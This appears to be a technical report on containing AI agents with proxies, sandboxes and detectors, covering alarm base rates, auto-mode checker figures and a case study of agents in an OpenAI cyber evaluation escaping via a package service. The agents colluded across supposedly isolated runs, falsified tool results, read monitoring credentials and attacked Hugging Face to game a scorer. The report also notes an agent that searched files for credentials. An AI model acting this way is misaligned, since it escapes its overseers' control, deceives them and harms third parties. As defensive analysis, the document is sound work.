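For administrators, NIST recommends distributed privilege, which requires several people or systems to act together to carry out an operation. An attacker then has to deceive or compromise all of them. But if a second person approves every change without reading it, the attacker only has to deceive or compromise the first, and the extra approval just slows the process.

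### Repeated attempts

The benefit of a second layer is clearest when an attacker can keep trying. Anthropic's prompt injection figures for Claude Opus 4.7 were about 0.1% for one attempt and 5–6% after 100 adaptive attempts, somewhat below the roughly 10% given by the formula for repeated attempts, 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

If 100 independent attempts each had a 0.1% chance of success, the formula would give 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰, or about 9.5%. Rounding could explain why this is higher than the reported figure, since a true single-attempt rate between 0.051% and 0.062% would round to 0.1% but produce 5–6% after 100 attempts. It could also be that a few test cases are easy to attack while most resist every attempt, so further attempts add less than the formula predicts. The two published figures aren't enough to distinguish these explanations, so the formula is only a rough guide.

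By the same formula, a single filter that misses 1% of attempts has about a 63% chance of letting at least one through in 100 independent attempts. Adding a second filter that also misses 1%, independently of the first, lowers the chance to about 1%. If 10% of the misses have a cause common to both filters, the chance is about 10%.

These results assume that an attacker must get past both filters at the same time. If a refusal reveals which filter produced it, the attacker may be able to work on one filter at a time, so the total effort is the sum of the effort for each filter rather than the product. Operators can make this harder by returning the same brief refusal from every layer. But detailed refusals, like those from the proxy in the Avalon-M1 report, help legitimate tools fail quickly and help developers fix the cause.

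### When another layer makes things worse

Some engineers object that each new layer gives attackers more code to attack, costs money and makes people overconfident. NIST's guide acknowledges much of this, warning that diversity can cost more than it is worth, that complex designs are harder to analyse, and that poorly designed lines of defence can hide a developing danger from the people in charge. Knight and Leveson also note that redundancy can make a system less reliable because it adds components that can fail.

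The point about attack surface applies especially to inspection proxies. Suppose the company sends traffic through two decrypting proxies in a row, and the first attaches the real code-host token. An upload to an unlisted server has to get past both, but the second proxy also receives the token, so a serious flaw in either could expose it. With the illustrative figures used above, the risk of a forbidden upload would fall from 1% to about 0.1% or less, while the risk of losing the token would rise from 1% to almost 2%. The company could avoid that increase by having the second proxy attach the token instead, so that the first handles only the placeholder.

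Every additional filter also wrongly refuses some legitimate requests. Littlewood and Strigini list false alarms, ownership costs and slower operation among the drawbacks of adding a detector. If two filters each wrongly refuse 1% of legitimate requests, and their errors are independent, together they refuse almost 2%. Developers who keep running into refusals may press for looser rules, which would weaken the protection the company was trying to improve.

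Overconfidence is harder to measure. Some advocates of multiple program versions argued that each version could be less reliable because voting would make up the difference, and there was even a proposal to buy software by mail order from hobbyists. This reasoning assumed that the versions would fail independently, which Knight and Leveson found to be false. A company would make a similar mistake if it put off reviewing its proxy's custom code because the agent already runs in a virtual machine. The virtual machine would not stop an upload that the proxy wrongly approved.

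A second layer can also hide the failure of the first. If the code host refuses every request that the proxy wrongly passes, the agent does no damage, and the company may not notice that its proxy is broken and only one layer still works. To prevent this, the company should investigate any request that the second layer stops but the first should have. It should also test each layer with the other switched off, using a test repository and a token that gives access to nothing valuable.

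The objection is right about a layer that doesn't stop the outcome in question, shares the first layer's most likely faults, or handles new secrets or hostile input without reducing the risk enough to justify that. It is much weaker against simple limits such as the single-repository token, which adds no code to the company's system and removes access the agent never needed. NIST's order of preference for secure design puts eliminating a hazard ahead of adding devices to control it. The company should therefore narrow the token and remove unnecessary destinations before it considers buying a second proxy.

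## What a detector is worth: false alarms, delay and response

Narrow tokens and short allowlists remove a lot of risk, but they leave some requests that no fixed rule can sort into good and bad. The company in the running example has to rely on detection for those. A detector can catch most violations and still be nearly useless if its alarms are almost all false or come too late for anyone to act.

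### Why most alarms can be false

*The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000) gives the standard account of the false alarm problem. Axelsson imagined a site with a couple of dozen users, whose computers write 1,000,000 audit records a day. The site suffers two intrusions a day, and each leaves traces in about ten records. The base rate, meaning the share of records related to an intrusion, is therefore about 20 in a million.

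The person on duty needs to know how likely it is that an alarm is real. Bayes' theorem gives the answer:

P(I | A) = P(I) × P(A | I) / [P(I) × P(A | I) + P(not I) × P(A | not I)]

I stands for an intrusion and A for an alarm. P(I) is the base rate, P(A | I) is the detector's catch rate, and P(A | not I) is its false alarm rate. Nearly all records at the site are innocent, so the false alarm rate applies to far more records than the catch rate does.

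If a detector catches every intrusion and raises a false alarm in only 1 of 100,000 innocent cases, about two-thirds of its alarms are real. If it catches only 70% of intrusions, that share drops only to 58%. But if the perfect detector's false alarm rate rises to 1 in 1,000, only about 2% of its alarms are real, and the site gets about 100 false ones a day. Axelsson thought everyone would ignore the alarms by that point.

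He had no computer security experiments to support this, so he drew on studies of people who run power stations, paper mills and large ships. These studies suggested that most operators stop trusting a device well before half its alarms are false. He also repeated old advice to burglars to break in while a building is in normal use, because the guards will be used to false alarms.

### The calculation for a coding agent

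Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives the figures needed to repeat the calculation for a modern agent. Auto mode uses a model to check actions, mainly for honest mistakes and overeager actions, where the agent tries to help but goes beyond what the user authorised. This checker missed 17% of overeager actions and blocked 0.4% of benign ones.

Suppose an agent takes 100,000 actions and 10 of them are overeager. The checker catches about 8 of the 10 and misses the other 2. It also blocks 0.4% of the other 99,990 actions, which is about 400. Of roughly 408 alarms, 8 are real, or 2%. If a person spent five minutes on each alarm, finding those 8 actions would take about 34 hours.

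The rate of 10 in 100,000 is an assumption, not a measurement, and the result depends heavily on it.

| Overeager actions in 100,000 | Caught | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8 | 400 | 0.2% |
| 10 | 8 | 400 | 2% |
| 100 | 83 | 400 | 17% |
| 1,000 | 830 | 396 | 68% |

The 17% is also uncertain, because Anthropic had only 52 real overeager actions to test. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 9% to 30%. This uncertainty has little effect on the share of alarms that are real. A checker that caught all 10 overeager actions would raise that share only to 2.4%, whereas halving the false alarm rate would raise it to 4%.

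Anthropic's design reflects this trade-off. A fast first stage misses only 6.6% of overeager actions but flags 8.5% of benign ones, which would mean about 8,500 false alarms in the example. A slower second stage then rechecks the flagged actions, which removes more than 8,000 of the false alarms but adds about one missed action.

Results also vary with the kind of action in the test. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports work with Apollo Research, an AI safety company, which inserted synthetic attacks into real coding sessions. The miss rate fell from 12% to 7% after Anthropic strengthened the checker. BestHub's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* summarises a stress test in which the checker missed 115 of the 142 actions (81%) that exceeded the agent's authority and blocked about 20% of the permitted ones. That test deliberately placed permitted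 and forbidden targets next to each other, so it doesn't contradict Anthropic's 17%. Still, operators can't assume a published catch rate will hold for their own agents.

These cases would probably be even harder for an inspection proxy, because it normally receives only the network request, while auto mode's checker can also read the user's messages. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the checker had detected the danger but wrongly treated it as something the user had agreed to. For example, a user who asks for a pull request to be cleaned up has not necessarily agreed to have its history overwritten.

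### Alarms for people and automatic refusals

The 2% figure is a serious problem if a person has to read every alarm, but much less serious if the control refuses the action and the agent tries something else. In auto mode, a refusal goes back to the agent with an instruction to find a safer way, so a false alarm usually leads to only one retry.

A person becomes involved only after three refusals in a row or 20 in a session. If false alarms were independent, a 0.4% false-alarm rate would mean that three particular benign actions in a row were all refused about once in 16 million times (0.004³). In practice, false alarms cluster because an agent may retry the same harmless command, but the rule still filters out most isolated mistakes. It also draws attention to an agent that keeps trying to exceed a limit. It does not stop a harmful action that is allowed on the first attempt.

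The company could treat its proxy's refusals the same way, logging them all but alerting someone only to a run of them or to serious ones.

Asking a person to approve each action in advance doesn't avoid the problem. Anthropic hired 1,053 testers for a coding study and, partway through each session, replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it, while auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands. Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

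This is close to the experiment that Axelsson lacked. However, the testers were not working on their own code and had less to lose than a real developer, and Anthropic had a commercial interest in the result. Even so, the decline within a session is hard to explain unless people were paying less attention.

Some of Anthropic's other evidence is weaker. It treats users' 97% approval rate for permission prompts as a sign that many click through by reflex, but if dangerous commands are rare, a perfectly careful user would also approve nearly all of them. Anthropic also reports that about 10% of sessions at Gusto, one of its customers, include a refusal, and calls this evidence that auto mode is useful. But at a false alarm rate of 0.4%, about 10% of 26-action sessions would include a refusal even if the agent never did anything wrong.

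An operator therefore has to look at what set off the alarms. Erbacher (2022) argues in *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity* that researchers should analyse false alarms as thoroughly as real detections. A set of 400 false alarms is unlikely to have 400 separate causes. If half of them come from one build tool that contacts an unusual address, one narrow rule could double the share of alarms that are real.

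### Whether anyone can act in time

A correct alarm prevents harm only if noticing the problem, deciding what to do and stopping the agent together take less time than the harm takes to complete.

Uploading a repository to a stranger's account can take one request and a few seconds. A control that checks the request before forwarding it can stop the upload, but one that alerts the security team can only report the loss. An intrusion that moves from system to system may take days, which leaves time for even a slow response.

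Reversibility matters as much as speed, because some harms are quick to cause but also quick to undo.

| Harm in the running example | Time to complete | What a late alarm still allows |
|---|---|---|
| The agent uploads source code to a stranger's account | One request | Working out what leaked; nobody can recall the copy |
| A flaw in the proxy discloses the code-host token | One request, though misuse may come later | Revoking the token before anyone uses it |
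| The agent adds a malicious change to its pull request | Until someone merges it | Rejecting the change |
| The agent breaks into other company systems | Hours or days | Stopping the run, cutting off the network and replacing keys |

In the first row, an alert after the upload does not protect that repository, though it may protect the next one, so the company needs something that prevents the upload. In the last row, an alert could prevent most of the damage if someone on duty has the authority to stop the agent.

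### Refusals, decoys and records

Refused requests are among the most useful things a proxy can log. A refusal means that the barrier worked and that something in the sandbox tried to do something it wasn't allowed to do. Many refusals are innocent, such as a library checking for updates, so the company needs to know what normal traffic looks like.

Some parts of a sandbox make false alarms easy to avoid. GitLab observes that traffic to a package proxy is monotonous, with short connections, small downloads and requests that mostly succeed. It suggests alerting on connections that stay open, large outbound transfers, repeated requests for packages that don't exist, and any use of administrative functions. Software that only installs packages has no reason to do most of these things, so false alarms should be rare.

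The company could also put in the virtual machine a decoy credential that no legitimate job needs, and have the proxy raise an alarm if the credential appears in a request. Reading the credential should not trigger the alarm, since a coding agent may have good reasons to read every file.

Such a decoy would suit a problem that Anthropic has seen. When one of its agents hit a login error partway through a task, it began searching configuration files for other credentials instead of asking for permission.

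A decoy can be valuable even if it catches very little. Suppose it catches only 1 of the 10 overeager actions in every 100,000, but only one legitimate action in a million sets it off. In a million actions, it would raise about ten real alarms and one false one, so about 91% of its alarms would be real. The company would still need other controls for the nine in ten overeager actions it missed, but staff would have good reason to take its alarms seriously.

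Anthropic used a simple decoy after its February phishing exercise. Staff had shared the malicious prompt in internal chat, and someone pointed out that some internal agents read that chat. Staff then added a distinctive string to the discussion so they would notice if an agent picked it up.

Records can help before a company switches on a new rule, as well as after an alarm. If the proxy stores each request with the rule that decided it, engineers can run old traffic through the new rule and count how many legitimate requests it would have refused. Without those records, they learn the false alarm rate from developers' complaints after the rule is on.

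The agent must not be able to alter these records. After the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, independent investigators found that about 7% of the agent transcripts they examined contained falsified tool results, all on a small scale. Someone who reads only the transcript may be misled about what the agent did. A proxy outside the sandbox can keep a separate record of network requests, but not of what happened inside the machine.

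Even an accurate record may not reveal misuse of permitted access. To detect an upload like the one from Cowork, the proxy would have to record which account received the data, not just the host and the result. Once engineers know which detail matters, they can often write a rule to block such uploads, as Anthropic did.

### Isolation can hide the agent from defenders

A strong boundary can also make detection harder, as it did when Cowork's virtual machine kept out companies' endpoint detection software. Anthropic writes that this is a problem for companies whose compliance rules depend on such monitoring, and advises other developers to plan for it early.

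Its remedy, event logs that administrators retrieve afterwards, adds delay. That may be acceptable for a three-day intrusion but not for an upload that takes three seconds. The proxy is more valuable as a detector here because it can monitor the agent's web traffic live from outside the machine. To detect file reads and new processes as they happen, the company would have to stream events out of the virtual machine and accept that an agent with full control of the machine could falsify them.

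The virtual machine is still worth keeping because it prevents harms that the endpoint software could at best have reported. The company can also recover some of the lost visibility by other means.

### OpenAI and Hugging Face, May to July 2026

The attack on Hugging Face tested both barriers and detectors. OpenAI was using ExploitGym, which tests whether a model can turn a known software flaw into a working attack. To measure its models' full capabilities, OpenAI had switched off the safeguards that customers' versions have. The agents ran in containers with no direct internet access. The sanctioned route out was Artifactory, an internal service that could fetch the software packages they needed from outside.

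Trouble began well before July. In May, agents in training runs started leaving notes for one another in the package service when their tasks depended on files they couldn't reach. They used the shared credentials OpenAI had given them and didn't exploit any flaw. By 26 May, some agents had also reached the internet through a flaw in the service.

| Date (2026) | Event | Response |
|---|---|---|
| 26 May | Agents reach the internet through the package service | Around this time, an internal team notices the messages and some forbidden internet access |
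| 26 June | Agents exploit another flaw and gain administrator rights over the service | No alert until the next day |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert about network scanning | Responders trace it to ExploitGym; on-call staff advise that the run need not stop |
| 4–5 July | Heavy agent activity makes the service unavailable, and monitoring raises an alert | Responders find the compromise, take the service offline and revoke the agents' credentials |
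| 6–7 July | OpenAI brings a rebuilt service online | It blocks the known flaw, reports it to the service's developer and resumes cyber evaluations |
| 8 July | Agents reach the internet through a separate, previously unknown flaw | OpenAI's account mentions no alert |
| 11–13 July | Agents compromise parts of Hugging Face's production systems | Hugging Face detects the intrusion and cuts off access |
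| 19 July | A monitoring tool raises an alert about unusual activity by the service's accounts | Responders begin stopping runs about five and a half hours later |
| 20 July | OpenAI finds evidence linking its agents to the attack | It informs Hugging Face and begins containment |

The agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, downloaded four private code repositories and gained administrator-level access to part of its infrastructure. They gained that access less than 13 hours after reaching the first server.

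For agents without direct internet access, the package service was the sole barrier to the internet. OpenAI's outbound network controls blocked one agent's direct attempt on 9 July, but the agent then got out through the package service, which needed wider network access than the sandbox had. On 5 and 6 July, OpenAI had repaired the flaw that its staff had found, removed the shared credential from new workloads and restricted what agents could ask the service to do. These changes were reasonable, but they left the service as the sole barrier, so one more flaw in it was enough for the agents to get out.

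Stopping the evaluation on 27 June would have limited the damage to the package service, but it would not have been enough to prevent the attack on Hugging Face. The runs that carried out that attack started after OpenAI had taken the old service offline, rebuilt it and resumed its evaluations. To prevent the attack, OpenAI would have had to respond to the first alert by changing the boundary, not just ending one run.

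The detectors worked better than the response to them. The alert on 27 June was real, and the decision not to stop was made after responders had correctly traced it to agents using the package service to exchange messages and move through the network. Some information also failed to reach the people who needed it. An internal team had noticed the messages in May, but OpenAI writes that their significance was still not apparent in early July to the leaders responsible for detection and response.

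Base rates may help explain the decision. Agents in a cybersecurity test are supposed to behave like attackers, so a port scan that would be alarming on an office computer may look routine there. But the base rate of real trouble was also much higher than usual. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, 198 of which no model had ever solved, and some of those may have been impossible. OpenAI found that 93% of the tasks that agents discussed in their messages were among these 198. An agent with an impossible task and plenty of time is far more likely to probe its surroundings than one fixing a failing test, so responders should have given the alert more weight.

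Staff had another chance to notice on 6 July, when the rebuilt service rejected three attempts to reach outside addresses about 35 hours before one succeeded. OpenAI's account does not link these refusals to any alert. If staff had treated them as a warning that agents were already testing the repair, they could have looked for other weaknesses before resuming the evaluations the next day.

On 19 July the delay was shorter but still harmful. The alert came at 12:03 UTC, and responders began stopping runs at 17:37. Less than three hours after the alert, agents had read 956 stored secrets. As Axios also reported, these included credentials for OpenAI's own monitoring tool. OpenAI doesn't describe any use of those credentials against the tool, but a detector may not stay reliable for long if agents can get its credentials.

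Hugging Face's detection was more effective. According to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the company found the intrusion itself, largely with AI. In the system SecurityBrief UK describes, language models pick out important signals from security data, and a combination of several signals revealed the attack. Hugging Face's technical timeline, which skybrian quotes in *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face*, puts the intruders inside its infrastructure for about two and a half days. The timeline covers about 17,600 actions that investigators recovered from logs.

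Detection therefore ended the attack, but only after the agents had taken code and credentials. Hugging Face could replace the credentials but could not undo the theft of the code.

### The independent review and outside criticism

OpenAI invited researchers from METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, to examine what the agents had done. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes their six days of work on OpenAI's premises. They found that about 1,200 agents, all meant to be isolated from one another, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face, which seems to have been aimed mainly at learning how the test's automatic scorer worked so that the agents could fool it.

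The review is good evidence of how the agents behaved. The investigators had about 1,300 transcripts and took no payment, although they accepted free use of OpenAI's models for the analysis. They used AI agents to read most of the material, and those agents were often unreliable. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the report, but the investigators say it removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where they note otherwise.

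OpenAI writes that no attempt it observed to manipulate records of tool use had affected the logs its graders or monitors receive, but Wijk and colleagues found altered results in the transcripts that OpenAI gave them. The two statements may concern different runs or logs, since OpenAI's appears in a discussion of training. An operator who relies on such logs would need to know which explanation is correct.

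The review did not cover whether OpenAI's safeguards were effective, how well the company investigated the incident or whether its planned repairs would work, so it cannot count as independent support for those repairs.

Outside critics focused more on the design. The Stack quoted Jason Keirstead of LangGuard AI, a security company, who argued that agents did not need access to a caching proxy to install software. He said they could ask a person or another agent outside the sandbox to put packages in a read-only location. He also asked why the environment allowed any route out, since high-security tests often use hardware that lets data travel only one way.

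His argument about the design is convincing for this kind of test. Evaluators with a fixed set of tasks can usually prepare the packages in advance, and a read-only folder doesn't fetch web pages. The design would suit the running example less well, because a developer's agent may need a library that nobody expected, and waiting for someone to approve each one would slow it down.

Keirstead also said there appeared to be no monitoring of the environment beyond recordings of the models' output. OpenAI later contradicted this, reporting that its tools had raised alerts on 27 June and 5 July. But he was right that nobody at OpenAI learned of the escape when it happened.

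The agents reached the internet through the package service, but the isolation around them failed too, so The Stack's early judgement also needs some correction. It reported that, according to OpenAI's disclosures up to then, the sandbox design was not the problem. A few weeks earlier, an OpenAI engineer had given a talk in favour of lightweight virtual machines over containers. The later report describes agents gaining full control of the virtual machine around their sandbox on 9 July. On 19 July, agents used a recently published Linux kernel flaw to escape from a container onto the machine beneath it. After the attack, OpenAI required all workloads in this environment to run in lightweight virtual machines.

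Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports researchers' view that better controls by themselves will not prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable. OpenAI is also changing how it trains its models, partly because it found that training had sometimes rewarded agents for probing their environment. Such changes could lower the base rate of dangerous behaviour, but they would not give an operator a firm limit on what an agent can reach.

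### OpenAI's repairs

OpenAI first removed the package service from the environment. Its longer-term plan puts high-risk workloads behind two layers of network isolation, one at the sandbox and another in the wider cluster. Technical controls block these workloads from reaching the internet, either directly or through another service, but they may use a tightly controlled store of cached internet material. Where both layers would refuse the same connection, a single flaw should no longer be enough to let it through, unless both layers fail from the same cause.

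OpenAI's changes to detection mainly concern the response to an alarm. Monitors check the models' written reasoning and actions, and the goal is to notify security and research staff within 30 minutes of detecting concerning activity. The most severe alerts page someone at any hour, and that person can end the experiment. If the teams cannot conclusively show within 30 minutes that an alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

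This rule reverses the burden of proof that seems to have applied on 27 June, when staff let the evaluation continue without having shown that the alert was harmless. But it can work only for alerts that are usually right. If only 2% of alarms were real, a team that couldn't quickly dismiss the false ones might pause as many as 49 harmless experiments for each dangerous one, and would soon face pressure to relax the rule. That is a good reason to reserve paging for serious events, such as an agent crossing a critical security boundary.

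OpenAI is also developing tools that can stop every evaluation of a given type across the company, and a way to end evaluations automatically if nobody answers a page. It is adding decoys, more sensors on the machines that run agents, and automatic tests of whether the controls still work.

Meeting the 30-minute goal would probably not stop an escape from the sandbox. GitLab reports that the agents compromised the package service within roughly the first half hour of the test. But more than three days passed between the first internet access on 8 July and the first confirmed leak from Hugging Face's production systems. A notification within 30 minutes, followed by a prompt decision to stop, would have left plenty of time to protect Hugging Face.

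OpenAI claims that its present monitoring would have caught the initial activity and paged its security team more than a day before the breach. The independent review did not test this claim. It is plausible, because the agents described their plans quite openly in their reasoning. But OpenAI improved its monitoring after studying this incident, so it knew what to look for. It also gives no false alarm rate, so outsiders cannot judge how seriously staff would have taken the page.

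OpenAI also ran the automatic reviewer from its coding product on records of the attack. In preliminary experiments, the reviewer would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each record. This is a good use of stored records, but it measures only the catch rate, and only on an attack that OpenAI already understood.

The name-lookup escape of 20 September was a better test. This time an alert led staff to stop the run. But the monitoring had underrated the severity of other escapes by the same route, and under OpenAI's new rules only severe alerts page anyone.

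## Choosing the proxy's role

OpenAI's staff had to judge alerts about a boundary that agents were already getting through. An operator can do much of that thinking in advance by working out, for each harm, whether anything besides the proxy would prevent it. The procedure below combines Anderson's test with questions about access, secrets and reversibility, and is not an established standard.

### A decision procedure

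An operator should go through the steps once for each harm.

1. Name the forbidden outcome precisely enough that someone could check later whether it happened. "The agent misuses data" is too vague, but "a customer record reaches a server outside the company" will do.
2. Suppose the proxy allows every request, and list what the agent can reach. Include internal services that the proxy can contact but the sandbox can't.
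3. Suppose an attacker takes over the proxy, and list what it holds, such as signing keys, credentials, network routes and logs.
4. Ask whether an isolation primitive, or a permission at the destination, could enforce the same rule. If so, enforce it there.
5. If nothing else can enforce the rule, test the proxy as a barrier. All relevant traffic has to pass through it, the agent must be unable to alter it, people must have examined its code closely, and its rules must match the claim.
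6. Ask whether anyone could reverse the harm before it becomes permanent.

If an outcome would remain impossible both when the proxy wrongly allows everything and when an attacker controls it, the proxy is only a detector for that outcome. Operators need to consider both failures because a proxy that wrongly allows everything still does its other jobs, such as attaching the code-host token only to requests for the code host. An attacker who controls the proxy can use it to give away the token, send new requests and change servers' responses.

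If the proxy fails the barrier test, the operator has to make a weaker claim, reduce the agent's access or not run the job. A weaker claim is easier to accept when the harm is reversible. For example, backups and a daily check can support the claim that no wrong change to a record lasts more than a day, even if the proxy misses many wrong changes, but they can't undo the leak of a file.

### The running example with public code

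If the repository in the running example is public, uploading its source code to a stranger's account does no harm, because anyone can already download it. The company should still check what else is in the virtual machine, since even a public project may have an unpublished security fix or a test file with real customer details.

If the proxy allowed everything, the agent could reach any website and any internal service that the proxy's machine can contact. The firewall around the sandbox doesn't protect those internal services, but the company can add a firewall on the other side of the proxy so that the proxy has no route to the internal network. The company can also add a separate network filter that allows traffic only to the hostnames of the three approved services, which protects other people's websites if the agent tries to attack them.

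The code host can enforce most of the remaining rules. The single-repository token limits what the agent can change, and the company can require a person to approve each change before anyone merges it.

An attacker who took over the proxy would get the token, the model API key and the key that signs substitute certificates. The narrow token would let them post unwanted pull requests until the company revoked it, and a spending limit at the model provider would cap the charges from a stolen API key. The attacker could also tamper with the libraries that the agent downloads, so the company should test the pull request again on a clean machine that gets its libraries by another route.

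With these controls in place, the proxy can be a detector that also blocks. It is still a barrier that keeps the token and the API key secret, but neither is worth much to a thief. A proxy without a long track record would be acceptable here.

The answer changes if the code is private. As in the Cowork disclosure, the agent could upload files to a stranger's account at an approved service. The token's limits don't apply to the stranger's credentials, so the proxy's rules about accounts and repositories would be the sole barrier. The company could remove that route by running its own code host with no accounts for outsiders. It would also have to prevent uploads to the public registry, for example by giving the agent a read-only copy of the packages it needs. If it can't make such changes, its proxy has to pass the barrier test, including the checks on young code.

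### An agent that writes to a customer database

Suppose a company has an agent that answers support messages and updates customer records through a database's web API. One customer writes that she has moved, and the agent changes her address. An attacker's message might persuade the agent to change someone else's address. Both API requests would have the same host, method and credential, and the virtual machine would not affect either. Only a control that compares the request's contents with what the customer asked for could tell them apart.

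*Containing the Autonomous Operator* (Podala Narasimha, 2026) describes the same difficulty for agents that manage Kubernetes, a system for running software across many machines. An agent may have good reason to change how many copies of a program are running, but setting the number to zero takes the program offline, so a rule has to check the request's arguments as well as the tool's name.

A fixed rule can forbid the number zero but can't determine whether a customer has really moved. A model could make a reasonable guess, but it can't be a barrier, for the reasons that apply to CrabTrap. The company should therefore not claim that the agent makes only the changes customers asked for, but it can greatly reduce the damage a wrong decision by the proxy could cause. Each row of this table adds a control to the ones above it.

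| Control | What the agent could do if the proxy allowed everything |
|---|---|
| One credential for the whole database | Read, change or delete all 100,000 records |
| A separate credential for each support ticket, valid only for that customer's record | Read, change or delete one record per ticket |
| A database that refuses deletions and keeps old values | Read one record per ticket and make changes that staff can restore |
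| A person's approval for refunds and changes to bank details | Read one record per ticket and make wrong changes to less sensitive details |

The ticket system has to issue the credential, because an agent that could request one for any customer could get around the limit. Podala Narasimha recommends exchanging the user's own token for a narrower one that names both the user and the agent, so the destination can check the permissions of both. The company also has to verify the customer's identity, because an attacker could open a ticket in someone else's name.

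If the agent handles 200 tickets in an eight-hour day, it could corrupt at most 200 records a day, or 0.2% of the total. A company that noticed within an hour would have about 25 to restore. These numbers are invented, but any company can do the same calculation for its own agent. Restoring an old address doesn't bring back a parcel already sent to the wrong one, so the company might also delay deliveries for a day after each address change.

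An incident in Australia shows why limits at the destination matter. According to GovTech Review's *ASD says beware of AI agents taking unexpected actions* (2026), an AI assistant reserved gym classes further ahead than the booking system's rules permitted. It also removed another customer from a waiting list without the user's explicit approval, and could not undo the removal. A proxy on the user's side would probably have seen only ordinary requests to the right website. The booking server was better placed to enforce the limit on advance bookings and to check whose place on the waiting list the user could change.

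Approval requests help only if people read them. Anthropic's testers approved most of the dangerous commands they saw, so the company should rarely ask for approval. In Podala Narasimha's design, an approval applies to one exact request and expires, so the agent can't use it for something else. NVIDIA similarly wants users to approve every instance of an action that would break the isolation rules, and considers a single approval that covers later repetitions inadequate. CrowdStrike's *Secure Agent Harness Execution*, an account of how that security company contains its own agents, describes a looser system in which an operator can approve an action for the rest of a run. This reduces interruptions, but it would be a poor choice for bank details, where the danger depends on the particular account number.

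The company also needs to control where the agent can send the records it reads. This agent doesn't need general web access, so the firewall can limit it to the database and the model API. The model provider will still receive whatever the agent reads, and Podala Narasimha lists this among the remaining risks.

With all these limits in place, the proxy's check on individual changes can be a detector that also blocks them. The proxy is still a barrier if it holds the credentials, but it should hold them only for open tickets. If the company can't tolerate even a few wrong changes, the agent should only propose changes for a person to make.

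### A high-risk evaluation of untrusted code

Suppose a laboratory has switched off a model's safeguards to measure how well the model can break into computers. The forbidden outcome is that the model's code reaches any system outside the test. That would harm other organisations, and the laboratory couldn't reverse the harm.

If a proxy in this environment allowed everything, the agent could reach the internet. The agent could also get out by taking over the proxy and using its outside route, which is roughly what happened with OpenAI's package service. An isolation primitive can block internet access completely by giving the sandbox no outside route, so the laboratory should do without the proxy and load any packages, documents and practice targets in advance.

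METR's *Isolation Levels* documents a "strict" setting in Hawk, METR's evaluation platform. In this setting, the sandbox has no internet access unless the person who configures the evaluation grants it. Its programs run without special privileges, and either gVisor or a small virtual machine separates them from the host's kernel. If the platform can't provide one of these controls, it does not start the run. METR warns that Hawk does not yet test for escape routes before a run, so evaluators should test the boundary themselves.

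Disconnecting the sandbox from the network doesn't block the web search and code execution tools that some model providers run on their own servers. METR advises evaluators to treat these tools as network access and leave them off in high-risk tests, unless the test is about them. Hawk can reject requests to use them, and its error message leaves out the setting that would permit them because the model under test might read the message.

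Commands and results also have to cross the boundary. *The Inspect Sandboxing Toolkit*, from the UK's AI Security Institute, describes a system that keeps the evaluation program outside the sandbox and sends commands in. The institute is considering whether a future agent might attack that program through the data the agent returns. A laboratory that removes the proxy should therefore examine the code that reads results, because that code is now part of the barrier.

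None of Hawk's stronger runtimes can give a sandbox access to a graphics processor, so a task that needs one runs in an ordinary container that shares the host's kernel. METR suggests compensating for the weaker isolation by cutting off internet access, monitoring more closely and requiring human approval, or by using dedicated machines. Dedicated machines are the safest of these options for testing whether a model can break out of computers, since an escape would reach nothing else of value.

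The laboratory can still use a detector. It could set up a program inside the test network that looks like a proxy, has no connection to the outside, and records every attempt to use it. The program would give early warning of an agent looking for a way out, and a flaw in it would not open a route to the internet.

### Three approaches to the proxy

Engineers disagree about how much of an agent's safety should depend on network policy. Tran and colleagues would make network policy the main control. They rely on the end-to-end argument, the network design principle that a function belongs at the endpoints if only the endpoints can carry it out completely. An agent is an endpoint that can't be trusted to restrain itself, so they conclude that the network should restrain it. In their design, a proxy beside each agent allows, edits or refuses requests, or asks the user. It applies fixed rules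 to clear cases and uses a model for those that depend on context.

This approach works with any agent framework and puts the rules in one place. It also addresses oversharing with approved services, which isolation can't prevent. Tran and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker could mislead the model by manipulating the context the agent supplies, and that their system can't control data once an outside service has it.

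The argument gives a good reason not to let an agent police itself, but it also leaves out the other endpoint, the service that receives the request, which is often trustworthy. In the database example, the database can restrict a credential to one record without any information about the agent's intentions. Network policy is most useful for destinations that the company doesn't control.

CrowdStrike describes four layers of isolation for containing its agents: a restricted network, a virtual machine, containers, and a kernel-enforced limit on the files and addresses each agent process can use. Separate checks inspect shell commands and tool calls, but the company doesn't rely on them for containment because each covers only one kind of action and an agent might find another. It reports that none of its offensive agents has escaped, but doesn't say how many tests it ran.

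Isolation protects the host and neighbouring systems well, but it is weaker against data theft. CrowdStrike's network layer can prevent exfiltration only to destinations it blocks, although CrowdStrike writes that the layer makes exfiltration impossible. Data in a request to an approved service would pass through all four containment layers even if each worked as designed. Two of those layers use filtering proxies, so even this design relies partly on proxies to limit where data can go.

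Removing the outside route avoids these arguments about judgement, but it limits what the agent can do. A support agent, for example, couldn't update a database outside the sandbox. This approach suits jobs where an escape would be very harmful and the evaluators can prepare what the agent needs.

These approaches conflict less than their advocates suggest. One company might use network policy to limit which services receive its data, a virtual machine to protect its servers, and a room of computers with no outside connection for its most dangerous tests.

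### What published guidance recommends

Official and industry guidance rarely uses the terms "barrier" and "detector", but the recommended design usually shows which role the proxy plays. A post from the Cloud Native Computing Foundation (CNCF) gives a worked example in which a proxy is the only way out of the sandbox. The most official advice is in the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), which six government agencies from Australia, the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom wrote together.

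| Source | Where the proxy fits | Role this implies |
|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA | One way to enforce mandatory limits on egress | Barrier against data theft |
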